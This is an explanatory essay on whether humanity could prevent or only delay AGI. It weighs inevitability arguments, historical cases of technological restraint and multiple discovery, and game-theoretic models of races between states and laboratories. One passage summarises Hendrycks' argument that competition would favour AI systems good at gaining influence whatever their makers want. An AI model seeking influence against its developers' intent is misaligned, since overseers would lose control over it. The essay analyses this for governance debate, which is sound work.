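# Can Humanity Prevent the Development of AGI? Inevitability, Species Replacement and the Record of Technological Restraint

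## What it would mean to prevent AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or surpasses humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other firms are trying to build one. Many people inside and outside those firms believe that AGI will arrive sooner or later whatever anyone decides, either because discoveries follow once earlier work makes them possible or because no company or country will let a rival get there first. Others reply that people choose which technologies to build and have more than once chosen not to build one. Whether humanity could prevent AGI is a different question from whether it should, and a person who wants or dreads AGI can hold either view on whether determined governments could stop it.

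The definition of AGI affects how hard it would be to prevent. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre counts a system as AGI only if its autonomy (ability to act without supervision), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks) all match or exceed those of the most capable humans. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A government could prevent AGI by Aguirre's definition and still permit a highly intelligent, broadly skilled system that works only under supervision, but that system might already be AGI by ARC Prize's definition.

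Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind describes it more concretely, in an essay that the Russian technology site iXBT summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), as a system that would reliably outdo large teams of specialists on tasks that take people years. People have lately blurred the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", but George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. If they were right,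 it is too late to prevent AGI, and the remaining question is whether humanity can prevent superintelligence.

People disagree sharply about whether the systems of late 2026 are AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and so did Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Neither gave a definition or a test, and according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) no generally accepted empirical test exists. The most careful measurement is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers games whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when it could carry its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In the second setup it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it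 AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not. Newer models have followed, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #195*. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, the proof had passed the main independent technical checks by 27 November, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not recognised it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had already arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions,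 a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. The best figures on the sceptical side are in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, which reports that on real work inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only for tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

### Four claims that debaters run together

"You can't stop AGI" can mean several things, and people slide between them in the course of one argument. Four claims need separating:

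1. **Feasibility.** It is possible to build AGI.
2. **Default.** Somebody will build it if nobody intervenes.
3. **Delay.** Intervention can make it arrive later.
4. **Prevention.** Intervention can keep it from arriving indefinitely.

The inevitability thesis is the claim that somebody will eventually build AGI whatever people decide, provided that it is feasible and civilisation survives. Anyone who holds it must reject the prevention claim but can accept the delay claim. They could consistently believe that a treaty would delay AGI by fifty years and that AGI is still inevitable. It is also consistent to think AGI feasible but not inevitable, as Aguirre does. He reports a strong scientific consensus that it is feasible and calls it "far from inevitable".

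A forecast from November 2026 shows how little support the evidence for one claim can give the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. The researchers estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for most of the speedup. Largely on that basis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts earlier. They now think 2027 will likely bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather keep it than the best human team working without AI, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

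The evidence has gaps. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that OpenAI found only a small acceleration when it examined its own models on a similar measure. If METR is right, the feasibility claim and the default claim both look stronger, but the delay claim is unaffected, because the forecasters made their prediction "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also urge such a slowdown, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which suggests they don't think their forecast rules one out.

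If the pause happened and worked, it would delay AGI but not necessarily prevent it, since a measure that holds for five years may not hold for fifty. Genewein estimates that the efficiency of training algorithms has grown three- to sixfold every year over the past decade. If that continued for five years under a fixed limit on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), developers could train a system within the limit that would have required 243 to 7,776 times as much compute at the start. That growth might not continue, because a ban would presumably drive away many of the people who find the improvements. Still, a government that wanted to prevent AGI would have to keep tightening its limit or stop the improvements themselves, and success in the first few years would be weak evidence that it could.

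The word "can" is also ambiguous. In one sense people can obviously prevent AGI, because nothing in physics forces an engineer to start a training run. Aguirre leans towards this sense when he describes his measures as practical and says that the key missing ingredient is "political and social will". A defender of inevitability will answer that governments and companies have reasons for what they want, and that those reasons favour building, so the will to abstain won't appear or won't last. For the question to be worth asking, "can" has to mean that actual governments, companies and researchers, with roughly the interests they have, could come to hold back and keep holding back. The dispute is then over what could change their reasons and for how long, and history can provide evidence about both.

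### What people might hold back from

Restraint means temporarily or permanently not developing or deploying a technology that an actor could pursue and has reason to want. A case counts only if it meets both conditions. A country without the chips to train a large model shows no restraint by not training one, and neither does a company that drops a product nobody would buy.

Delay is restraint that postpones a technology's arrival without ruling it out. Relinquishment is restraint meant to be permanent, giving up a technology or the research that leads to it. The computer scientist Bill Joy popularized the term in a 2000 essay on dangerous technologies. The result of restraint can differ from its intention. Legislators might renew a six-month pause for a century, while a ban meant to be permanent might collapse within a decade, in which case relinquishment would only have delayed the technology.

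People can also hold back at different stages. Restraint on research means not seeking the knowledge. Restraint on development means not building the system, even if people know how. Restraint on deployment means the owner has built the system but keeps it from customers and the public. Restraint on use means the system has been released, but rules limit what anyone may do with it.

Whether AGI is preventable depends a great deal on the stage at which it is to be stopped. An AGI that a company has built but not released has not been prevented. This case is plausible, since the AGI Society notes that OpenAI credited an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra with its proposed solution to another celebrated mathematical problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Keeping a system in-house also does not ensure that only its maker has it. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably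 steal the training recipe for an automated researcher, and maybe the trained model too.

One restriction on use could also slow development. If METR is right that AI systems are doing much to speed up AI research, then banning their use in that research would delay more advanced systems. Research and development are hard to separate in AI. Aguirre describes the most powerful systems as the products of massive computational experiments, and a laboratory that wants to know what a larger model can do generally finds out by training it. A rule that allowed the experiment but banned the product would therefore have to ban something that already existed. Aguirre's proposal avoids this problem by capping the computation used to train and run AI systems, whatever the purpose.

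### Who would have to decide

Humanity has never made a decision as a single body. States, companies and individual researchers make the decisions, and they want different things. According to Aguirre, companies hope to capture a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output by automating labour. Governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership and privately think of a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Researchers can refuse to do the work, publish a method that others wanted kept secret, or take what they know to another employer.

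Preventing AGI would require every actor capable of building it to abstain. If ten actors could each build it alone, and each independently had a 90% chance of abstaining, the chance that all ten would abstain is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each had a 99% chance of abstaining, the chance would be about 90%. These chances would fall if there were more actors or if each had to decide again in later years.

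Real actors do not decide independently, though. One company's rush to build AGI can prompt others to do the same, which makes prevention harder than the arithmetic alone would indicate. But a government can bind every company on its territory at once, and Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Prevention may therefore require the consent of considerably fewer parties than would like to build AGI. The size of that smaller group, and whether it stays small, matters more than what "humanity" wants.

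The same facts explain why restraint by one party differs so much from restraint by agreement. A company that stops unilaterally removes only its own contribution. That delays AGI if the company was far ahead, but perhaps not by much if several others were level with it. In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes the resulting reasoning inside AI laboratories that if they don't build AGI, someone less responsible will. Coordinated restraint is meant to remove that excuse, whether the laboratories agree among themselves or governments impose the limits. But each party then needs to know whether the others are complying, a problem that a company acting alone doesn't have.

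### The positions

People on all sides argue from comparisons, mainly with the Neanderthals and with technologies that societies have limited or forgone. Aguirre's closing chapter, *The choice before us*, notes that when humans last shared the Earth with other minds that spoke and built technology, 40,000 years ago, those minds died out, at least partly because of humans. Aguirre's examples of limited or forgone technologies include nuclear technologies, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans.

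Some of the people building AGI call it inevitable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", and the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement in favour of faster technological progress, likens progress to an engine that nobody can stop. Lovely, who quotes both in order to disagree, also describes a simpler argument for inevitability, that AGI is too useful for everyone to forgo and anyone who abstains leaves it to someone else.

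A second camp holds that people can delay AGI but not prevent it forever. Knowledge accumulates and computing gets cheaper, so restraint becomes harder to sustain each year. Much of the current case for slowing down is compatible with this view but does not depend on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. His argument requires only that AGI can be delayed. The same is true of Zvi's remark, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, that collective action by laboratories or governments would lengthen the time until superintelligence.

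Lovely and Aguirre hold that people can prevent AGI if they choose to. Lovely sees technology as the product of deliberate human choices, which powerful forces influence but do not dictate. Aguirre calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". He does not ask people to give up AGI for good, and would leave open the option of going further if strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue ever favoured it. But he claims that people could keep AGI unbuilt for as long as they wanted to, which is a much stronger claim than that they could slow it down.

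## The argument that every feasible technology gets discovered

Aguirre's claim that people could keep AGI unbuilt for as long as they wanted conflicts with an old view that discoveries arrive once earlier work has made them possible, and that human wishes change little except the date. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, give the fullest recent version of this view in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers will "only delay the inevitable". They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now, including AI that can replace people in virtually every job, which would be AGI or close to it. They end by inviting software engineers to apply to Mechanize, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

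They argue that an invention has to wait for its prerequisites. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before they had learned to generate it. Once the prerequisites exist, several people tend to make the invention independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice that an application would follow) for an almost identical design the same day. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran the first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's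 revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact develop the same technologies and institutions. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that physics and economic incentives lead every society to it. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, terraced fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, the concept of zero and tax collectors.

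Few people would dispute that inventions have prerequisites. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a chart of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, whose compiler holds that inventions always descend from something earlier. But prerequisites only limit how early an invention can arrive, and having all of them doesn't guarantee that it will. The GPT-4 example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia's revenue came from customers who chose to buy chips, so the prerequisite was itself partly the result of people's decisions. The case for inevitability therefore depends on simultaneous discovery and convergence.

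### How common multiple discovery is

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 simultaneous discoveries in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples" and noted that people had been rediscovering the idea for centuries. Barnett and colleagues quote his view that discoveries made only once are the ones "requiring special explanation". He went further, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death and were made again by other scientists.

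But Merton thought discoveries depend partly on what people do. He wrote that they become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He also noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make success likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of scientists far enough, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was arguing against stingy research grants, but his reasoning also suggests that a government could delay a discovery by funding fewer scientists to work on it.

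A list of multiple discoveries also can't show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure the rate. Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that rivals beat scientists to publication on about 2.5% of projects. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents, even a generous count puts the rate at only about 0.02%. Clancy then supposes that a scientist drops an idea and that the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2% to 3% a year. The idea would probably still be unpublished after 20 years, with a chance of between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54% to 67%.

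An idea is more likely to be discovered if people can see in advance that it is important, because more of them work on it. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of discovery is 10%, the chance that an idea remains undiscovered after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the major parts of human knowledge would have been discovered anyway but smaller parts might not have been, and that the discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Hardly any idea has ever looked more important in advance than AGI. The measured rates are therefore evidence against the claim that every feasible technology gets discovered, but they favour the claim that AGI will be, if it is feasible.

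Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton's theory on a much larger scale, using 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that scored well on the disruption index. A paper's score is high when later papers cite it without also citing the sources it built on. They counted papers that had displaced the same earlier work as multiples, and found that breakthroughs do come in multiples. It is doubtful how much this shows, because two papers can displace the same earlier work without making the same discovery. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the index as vague and invalid. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) finds that the index can also undercount multiples, because it can miss a simultaneous discovery when one discoverer cites the other.

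Li and colleagues' more useful result is evidence that scientists converge on the same problems and influence one another. If many scientists each had a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, and discoveries with many discoverers would be extremely rare. The team found far more of them than this distribution would produce, both in their own data and in three other collections, including Merton's 264 cases. Li and colleagues still think breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but say funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when they happen.

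### The completion conjecture and human nature

Rates of rediscovery over 20 years are weak evidence about what happens over centuries. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the Technological Completion Conjecture. He argued that even a capability nobody is pursuing becomes easier to reach, because general progress may open an indirect route to it or make the neglected direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For AGI, this means that a ban on large training runs would not stop mathematics, neuroscience and chip design from advancing, and those advances might one day let a small group do what now takes a large company.

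Bostrom is much less of a determinist than Barnett and colleagues. He allows that a second run of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, and he describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach, or people might be able to develop a technology and never do it, even though science continues elsewhere. Permanent restraint on AGI would be an example of the second case, so using the conjecture as evidence that such restraint will fail assumes the point in dispute. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research in general to stop. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it, but this is little reassurance to anyone who wants AGI not to exist at all.

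People who doubt that science could continue without developing AGI often appeal to human nature. Researchers are curious, enjoy hard problems, and want credit for solving them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a security hearing in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. Merton reports that a sample of eminent American scientists named curiosity as the main motive for their work, followed by rivalry, which has further effects when the rivals are companies or states. His rule of thumb was that if a biography says a scientist cared little about being first, the reader will probably soon find him in a fight over it. A biography of the surgeon William Halsted quotes his colleague Harvey Cushing calling him indifferent to who was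 first, then about twenty pages later prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated another man's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

Such motives make it nearly certain that some people will want to build AGI, but they don't provide the funding. Unlike a mathematician, who can work with a pencil, an AI researcher currently needs an employer that has a data centre and also wants AGI. Merton attributed the quarrels over priority to the reward system of science, with its excessive emphasis on originality, rather than to human nature, and a profession can change what it rewards. The argument from curiosity would be much stronger if individuals could afford to build AGI.

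### Why permanence is harder than delay

Simple arithmetic shows the difference between postponing a discovery and preventing one. Suppose that k teams are trying to build AGI and that each succeeds independently at a constant rate of r per year. The rates add, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(kr) years. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates. With ten teams and r = 0.1, the expected wait is 1 year. If one team abstains, it rises to 1/(9 × 0.1), or 1.11 years, a delay of about 41 days. If nine abstain, the remaining team takes 10 years on average.

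If nine of the ten teams abstained, they would thus delay AGI by nine years, which could matter a great deal, but they would come nowhere near preventing it. The chance that the last team would not have succeeded after a century is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

The independence assumption is certainly false, and Li and colleagues' data suggest that it is false for discovery in general. The estimated delay could therefore be too short or too long. If the teams learn from each other's published work, the last one slows down when the others stop, and the wait is longer than 10 years. If all ten are held up by the same missing component, such as a better chip that somebody else is developing, ten teams finish hardly sooner than one, and stopping nine of them delays the discovery by much less than nine years.

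Now suppose that everyone does stop, under a ban that has some chance of failing each year. If that chance is 1% for every year the ban is in force, the ban survives a century with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. At 0.1% a year, the figure is 90%. But any constant risk, however small, makes the ban almost certain to fail eventually. A ban can last indefinitely only if the risk falls over time.

| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
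|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1%, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every 20 years | 99% | 41% | 0% |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 92% | 75% | 75% |

A ban that starts out ten times as fragile as another can still last longer if it keeps getting stronger. An observer could learn almost nothing from the first decade about which kind of ban it was. Bostrom's point that neglected routes get easier is a reason to expect the risk of failure to rise, so anyone who believes in prevention needs some reason to expect that risk to fall permanently.

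### Delays, detours and chance

*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on the determinist side, says that proving the theory would require re-running history and seeing the same inventions appear in roughly the same order. Nobody can do that, so both sides argue from historical cases, some of which fit the theory badly. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass 2,000 years ago, and the Egyptians had water clocks long before that, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass reported in Asterisk is an Italian painting from 1338. By then Europe already had mechanical clocks. If an invention promptly followed once its prerequisites existed, someone should have made an hourglass more than a thousand years earlier.

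In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago criticises the essay's use of the Aztecs. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He also cites a Greek mechanical computer from the second century BC, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two millennia. He accepts that civilisations often converge, but denies that they must or that they do so in the same order.

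The wheel is stronger evidence against determinism than for the claim that AGI can be prevented. It shows that one civilisation can do without a technology, but other civilisations had the wheel, and preventing AGI would require all of them to do without it. The hourglass is a better case because, as far as anyone can tell, nobody had one. But people seem not to have thought of it, rather than to have decided against it, and such an oversight is hard to imagine for a technology that several of the world's richest companies are trying to build.

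Drago's distinction between converging in general and converging in every particular has better support from the history of science. The First World War split researchers into two camps, and as Clancy recounts, the share of citations going to work from the other side fell by 85% relative to its pre-war level. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two camps' subjects also drifted further apart every year until the war ended. The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for longer. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Yet Soviet results don't clearly seem to have transformed American mathematics when they arrived. That fits the idea that both sides had already found most of the important things. If the same is true of AGI, humanity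 has more control over what kind of system comes first than over whether one comes at all.

The timing of a discovery also depends on people's choices. Drago argues that Google did not maximise its profits when it published the design of the transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models), and that donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start. He thinks that choices like these brought AGI decades closer.

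Some critics go further and argue that single events can change the course of history because small differences compound. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had judged otherwise, nuclear war might have followed. This is a good objection to the claim that the future of civilisation is already fixed, but a weaker one to the inevitability thesis, which applies only if civilisation survives. Refuting that thesis would require single events that could permanently prevent a technology while civilisation otherwise continued, and a chance event that delays one team usually leaves the others working.

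A different reply is that Barnett and colleagues treat people's ability to coordinate as fixed. They infer from past failures to stop useful technologies (they exempt those with good substitutes) that such efforts will always fail. But the Aztecs and the Spanish of 1519 had no institution through which they could have agreed to anything, whereas governments now have many and may build better ones. A civilisation that coordinated well could choose which technologies to develop. Those who believe AGI can be prevented need a reason of this kind, because improving coordination could make a ban's yearly risk of failure fall. Coordination would have to improve faster than AGI gets cheaper, however, and well before anyone builds it.

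### How much depends on views of history

More knowledge about AI would settle only part of this dispute. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) studies a related disagreement between "transformationalists", who think AGI will transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether people can build a non-biological intelligence and would recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. They think that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, and that people rely instead on beliefs about how history works.

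One of their examples is the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth in the record of technology, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees S-shaped curves that will flatten out. An S-curve in its early stages looks much like an exponential, so it is hard to tell from the record so far who is right. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now around 92% and still rising.

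The choice of time span also matters for whether AGI can be prevented. The hourglass is evidence against the idea that inventions promptly follow their prerequisites, even if "promptly" means within ten lifetimes, but it fits the idea that someone will make them within two thousand years. Drago complains that determinists make their theory unfalsifiable if they can always ask for more time. Other parts of the dispute are more ordinary factual questions, such as how many teams could build AGI and how quickly the cost is falling.

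Fisher and Severini also worry that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first. The two argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

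## The argument that competition forces development

Competition can make a technology hard to refuse even for people who would rather not have it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the classic version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he expected machines more intelligent than humans within thirty years. He held that if such machines are possible, somebody will build them even if every government in the world is "in deadly fear" of the result. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

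The argument from competition is more convincing for the early steps than for the last one. A government terrified of superhuman machines would see little advantage in being the first to make one. But most improvements in automation are useful and not very dangerous, and a country that gave them up would become poorer while its rivals moved closer to the dangerous step. Vinge also thought that competition would weaken safety precautions. In his view, rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it clearly less able than a machine without them, so people would favour the more dangerous kind. He still left some room for choice, comparing humanity to someone who starts an avalanche and can't stop it but may influence where it goes.

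### Selection among rival groups

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained his theory of why competition would have this effect to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He wanted to explain why historians who study an invention up close find people making choices, arguing over rival designs and going down dead ends, while those who study centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both groups are right at their own scale. A community can adopt or refuse a technology as it likes for a while, but it needs resources and has to survive its neighbours. If one group adopts something that makes it richer or stronger, the others eventually have to copy it or lose their resources to that group. Christopher Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* puts forward a similar theory, in which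 a higher level of technology raises the chance that a society survives economic and military conflict.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years. By his account, they brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return in a year with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a new government, which set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have fallen so far behind and survived.

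The case is good evidence that one country's restraint lasts only as long as stronger countries leave it alone. It is weaker evidence about a worldwide ban, because there would be no outside power like the United States, which sent Commodore Perry to Japan. The ban would still have to prevent such a power from emerging. If AGI quickly gave its owner a large advantage, other countries would have much less than two centuries to respond.

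Selection also favours only technologies that help whoever adopts them. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it, so a state would gain nothing by building it first. Competition normally exposes such mistakes by ruining the people who make them, but this doesn't help if the first mistake ruins everyone. States would have to foresee the danger, and Dafoe's theory allows for foresight. He compares it to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a plane and waiting for it to crash, and notes that much of the pressure of war works through people's fear of it. If competition works largely through what leaders expect, it can push them towards AGI only if they expect AGI to be an advantage.

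In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that selection acts on AI developers and their systems. Companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI, and spend less effort on caution, will tend to outcompete those that hold back. He expected the systems that spread to be the ones that are good at gaining influence, whatever their makers wanted. Within one country, this depends on what the government lets companies profit from, since it can take away a reckless firm's licence. No government has that power over other countries, so the argument is strongest for competition between states.

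### A game with two players

A small game shows when competition really does force two states to build. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Each state either builds AGI or holds back. If anyone builds, a catastrophe strikes both states with probability p and costs each of them 90. If there is no catastrophe, a state that builds alone gains 10 and the state left behind loses 5, while two states that both build gain 4 each. If neither builds, both get 0. The expected payoffs are:

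- both build: 4(1 − p) − 90p = 4 − 94p each
- one builds: 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p for the builder, and −5(1 − p) − 90p = −5 − 85p for the other
- neither builds: 0 each

If a state is sure that its rival will build, building is better than holding back by (4 − 94p) − (−5 − 85p) = 9(1 − p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The state faces the risk either way, and building gives it a share of the gains. If it is sure that its rival will hold back, it should build only if 10 − 100p is above 0, or p is below 10%. Both states prefer a race to mutual restraint only if 4 − 94p is above 0, or p is below 4/94, about 4.3%.

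| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Both build | Builds alone | Left behind | Neither builds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1 | 8 | −6.7 | 0 | Both build, and are glad to |
| 7% | −2.6 | 3 | −11 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −14.8 | −10 | −22 | 0 | Assurance game |

Vinge's argument holds only if states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building AGI, no matter what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built it. States can't rely on a promise to hold back unless somebody can enforce it, because each would gain by breaking it.

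In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if and only if it is confident that the other will. Neither state would gain by breaking a promise that the other was keeping. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if the two trust each other, and a race is stable if they don't. The greater the danger, the less trust they need. With p at 12%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 42% with p at 20%, and to 10% with p at 50%.

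These figures depend heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If a government thought being at a rival's mercy was as bad as the catastrophe, and so put the loss at 90 instead of 5, the confidence it needed at p = 20% would rise from 42% to 88%. Much of the disagreement between people who want a race and people who want a treaty is about the size of this loss.

The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Suppose instead that each project has its own independent chance p of causing the catastrophe, so that two projects cause one with probability 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 20%, the risk from two builders is 36%. If its rival builds, a state can then expect −29.8 from joining the race and −22 from staying out, so it should stay out. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever p is above 10%, whatever the other side does, so the two states don't need to trust each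 other. Below 10% things get worse, because the prisoner's dilemma now starts at a risk of about 2.2%.

The two projects' risks are probably partly correlated, since both would fail if AGI is very hard to control and neither would if it is easy. A second project would therefore add less risk than if its chance of failure were independent of the first's. At p = 20%, it would have to add about 7.7 percentage points to the risk before a state did better by staying out of a race its rival had already joined.

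### When the players disagree

In the argument so far, both states agree about p, but AI researchers don't agree about it and governments probably won't either. If two governments disagree, one optimist is enough to start a race. Suppose one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 7%. The more optimistic one builds regardless of what its rival does. The other can work this out, so it builds too, although it thinks the race is a terrible idea.

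An enforceable treaty could still help, because the optimistic government, which puts the risk at 7%, also prefers mutual restraint to a race. If it put the risk at 2%, it would refuse such a treaty, since it would expect to gain 2.1 from racing. But the worried government expects to lose 14.8, so it could offer the optimist 5 to stop, and both would be better off by their own estimates.

Having more players makes the problem worse even if none of them are rivals. Imagine 20 laboratories run by well-meaning people who would build AGI only if they thought it was good for the world. Suppose that building it would be a mistake and that each laboratory independently has a 5% chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the chance of error and n is the number of laboratories. Here it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's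 curse, which arises when any member of a group can act alone, so the most mistaken member decides the outcome for everyone.

The curse is milder if the laboratories make the same mistakes, as they may if they read the same research. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, the chance of a mistaken decision to build would stay at 5%. The remedy is to stop laboratories from deciding alone. If building required a majority of the 20, and their errors were independent, the chance would be less than one in a billion. A laboratory can apply some of this reasoning on its own by treating the others' restraint as evidence that it has overlooked something.

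### Racing with less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Its payoff if a rival wins safely depends on how hostile the teams are to each other.

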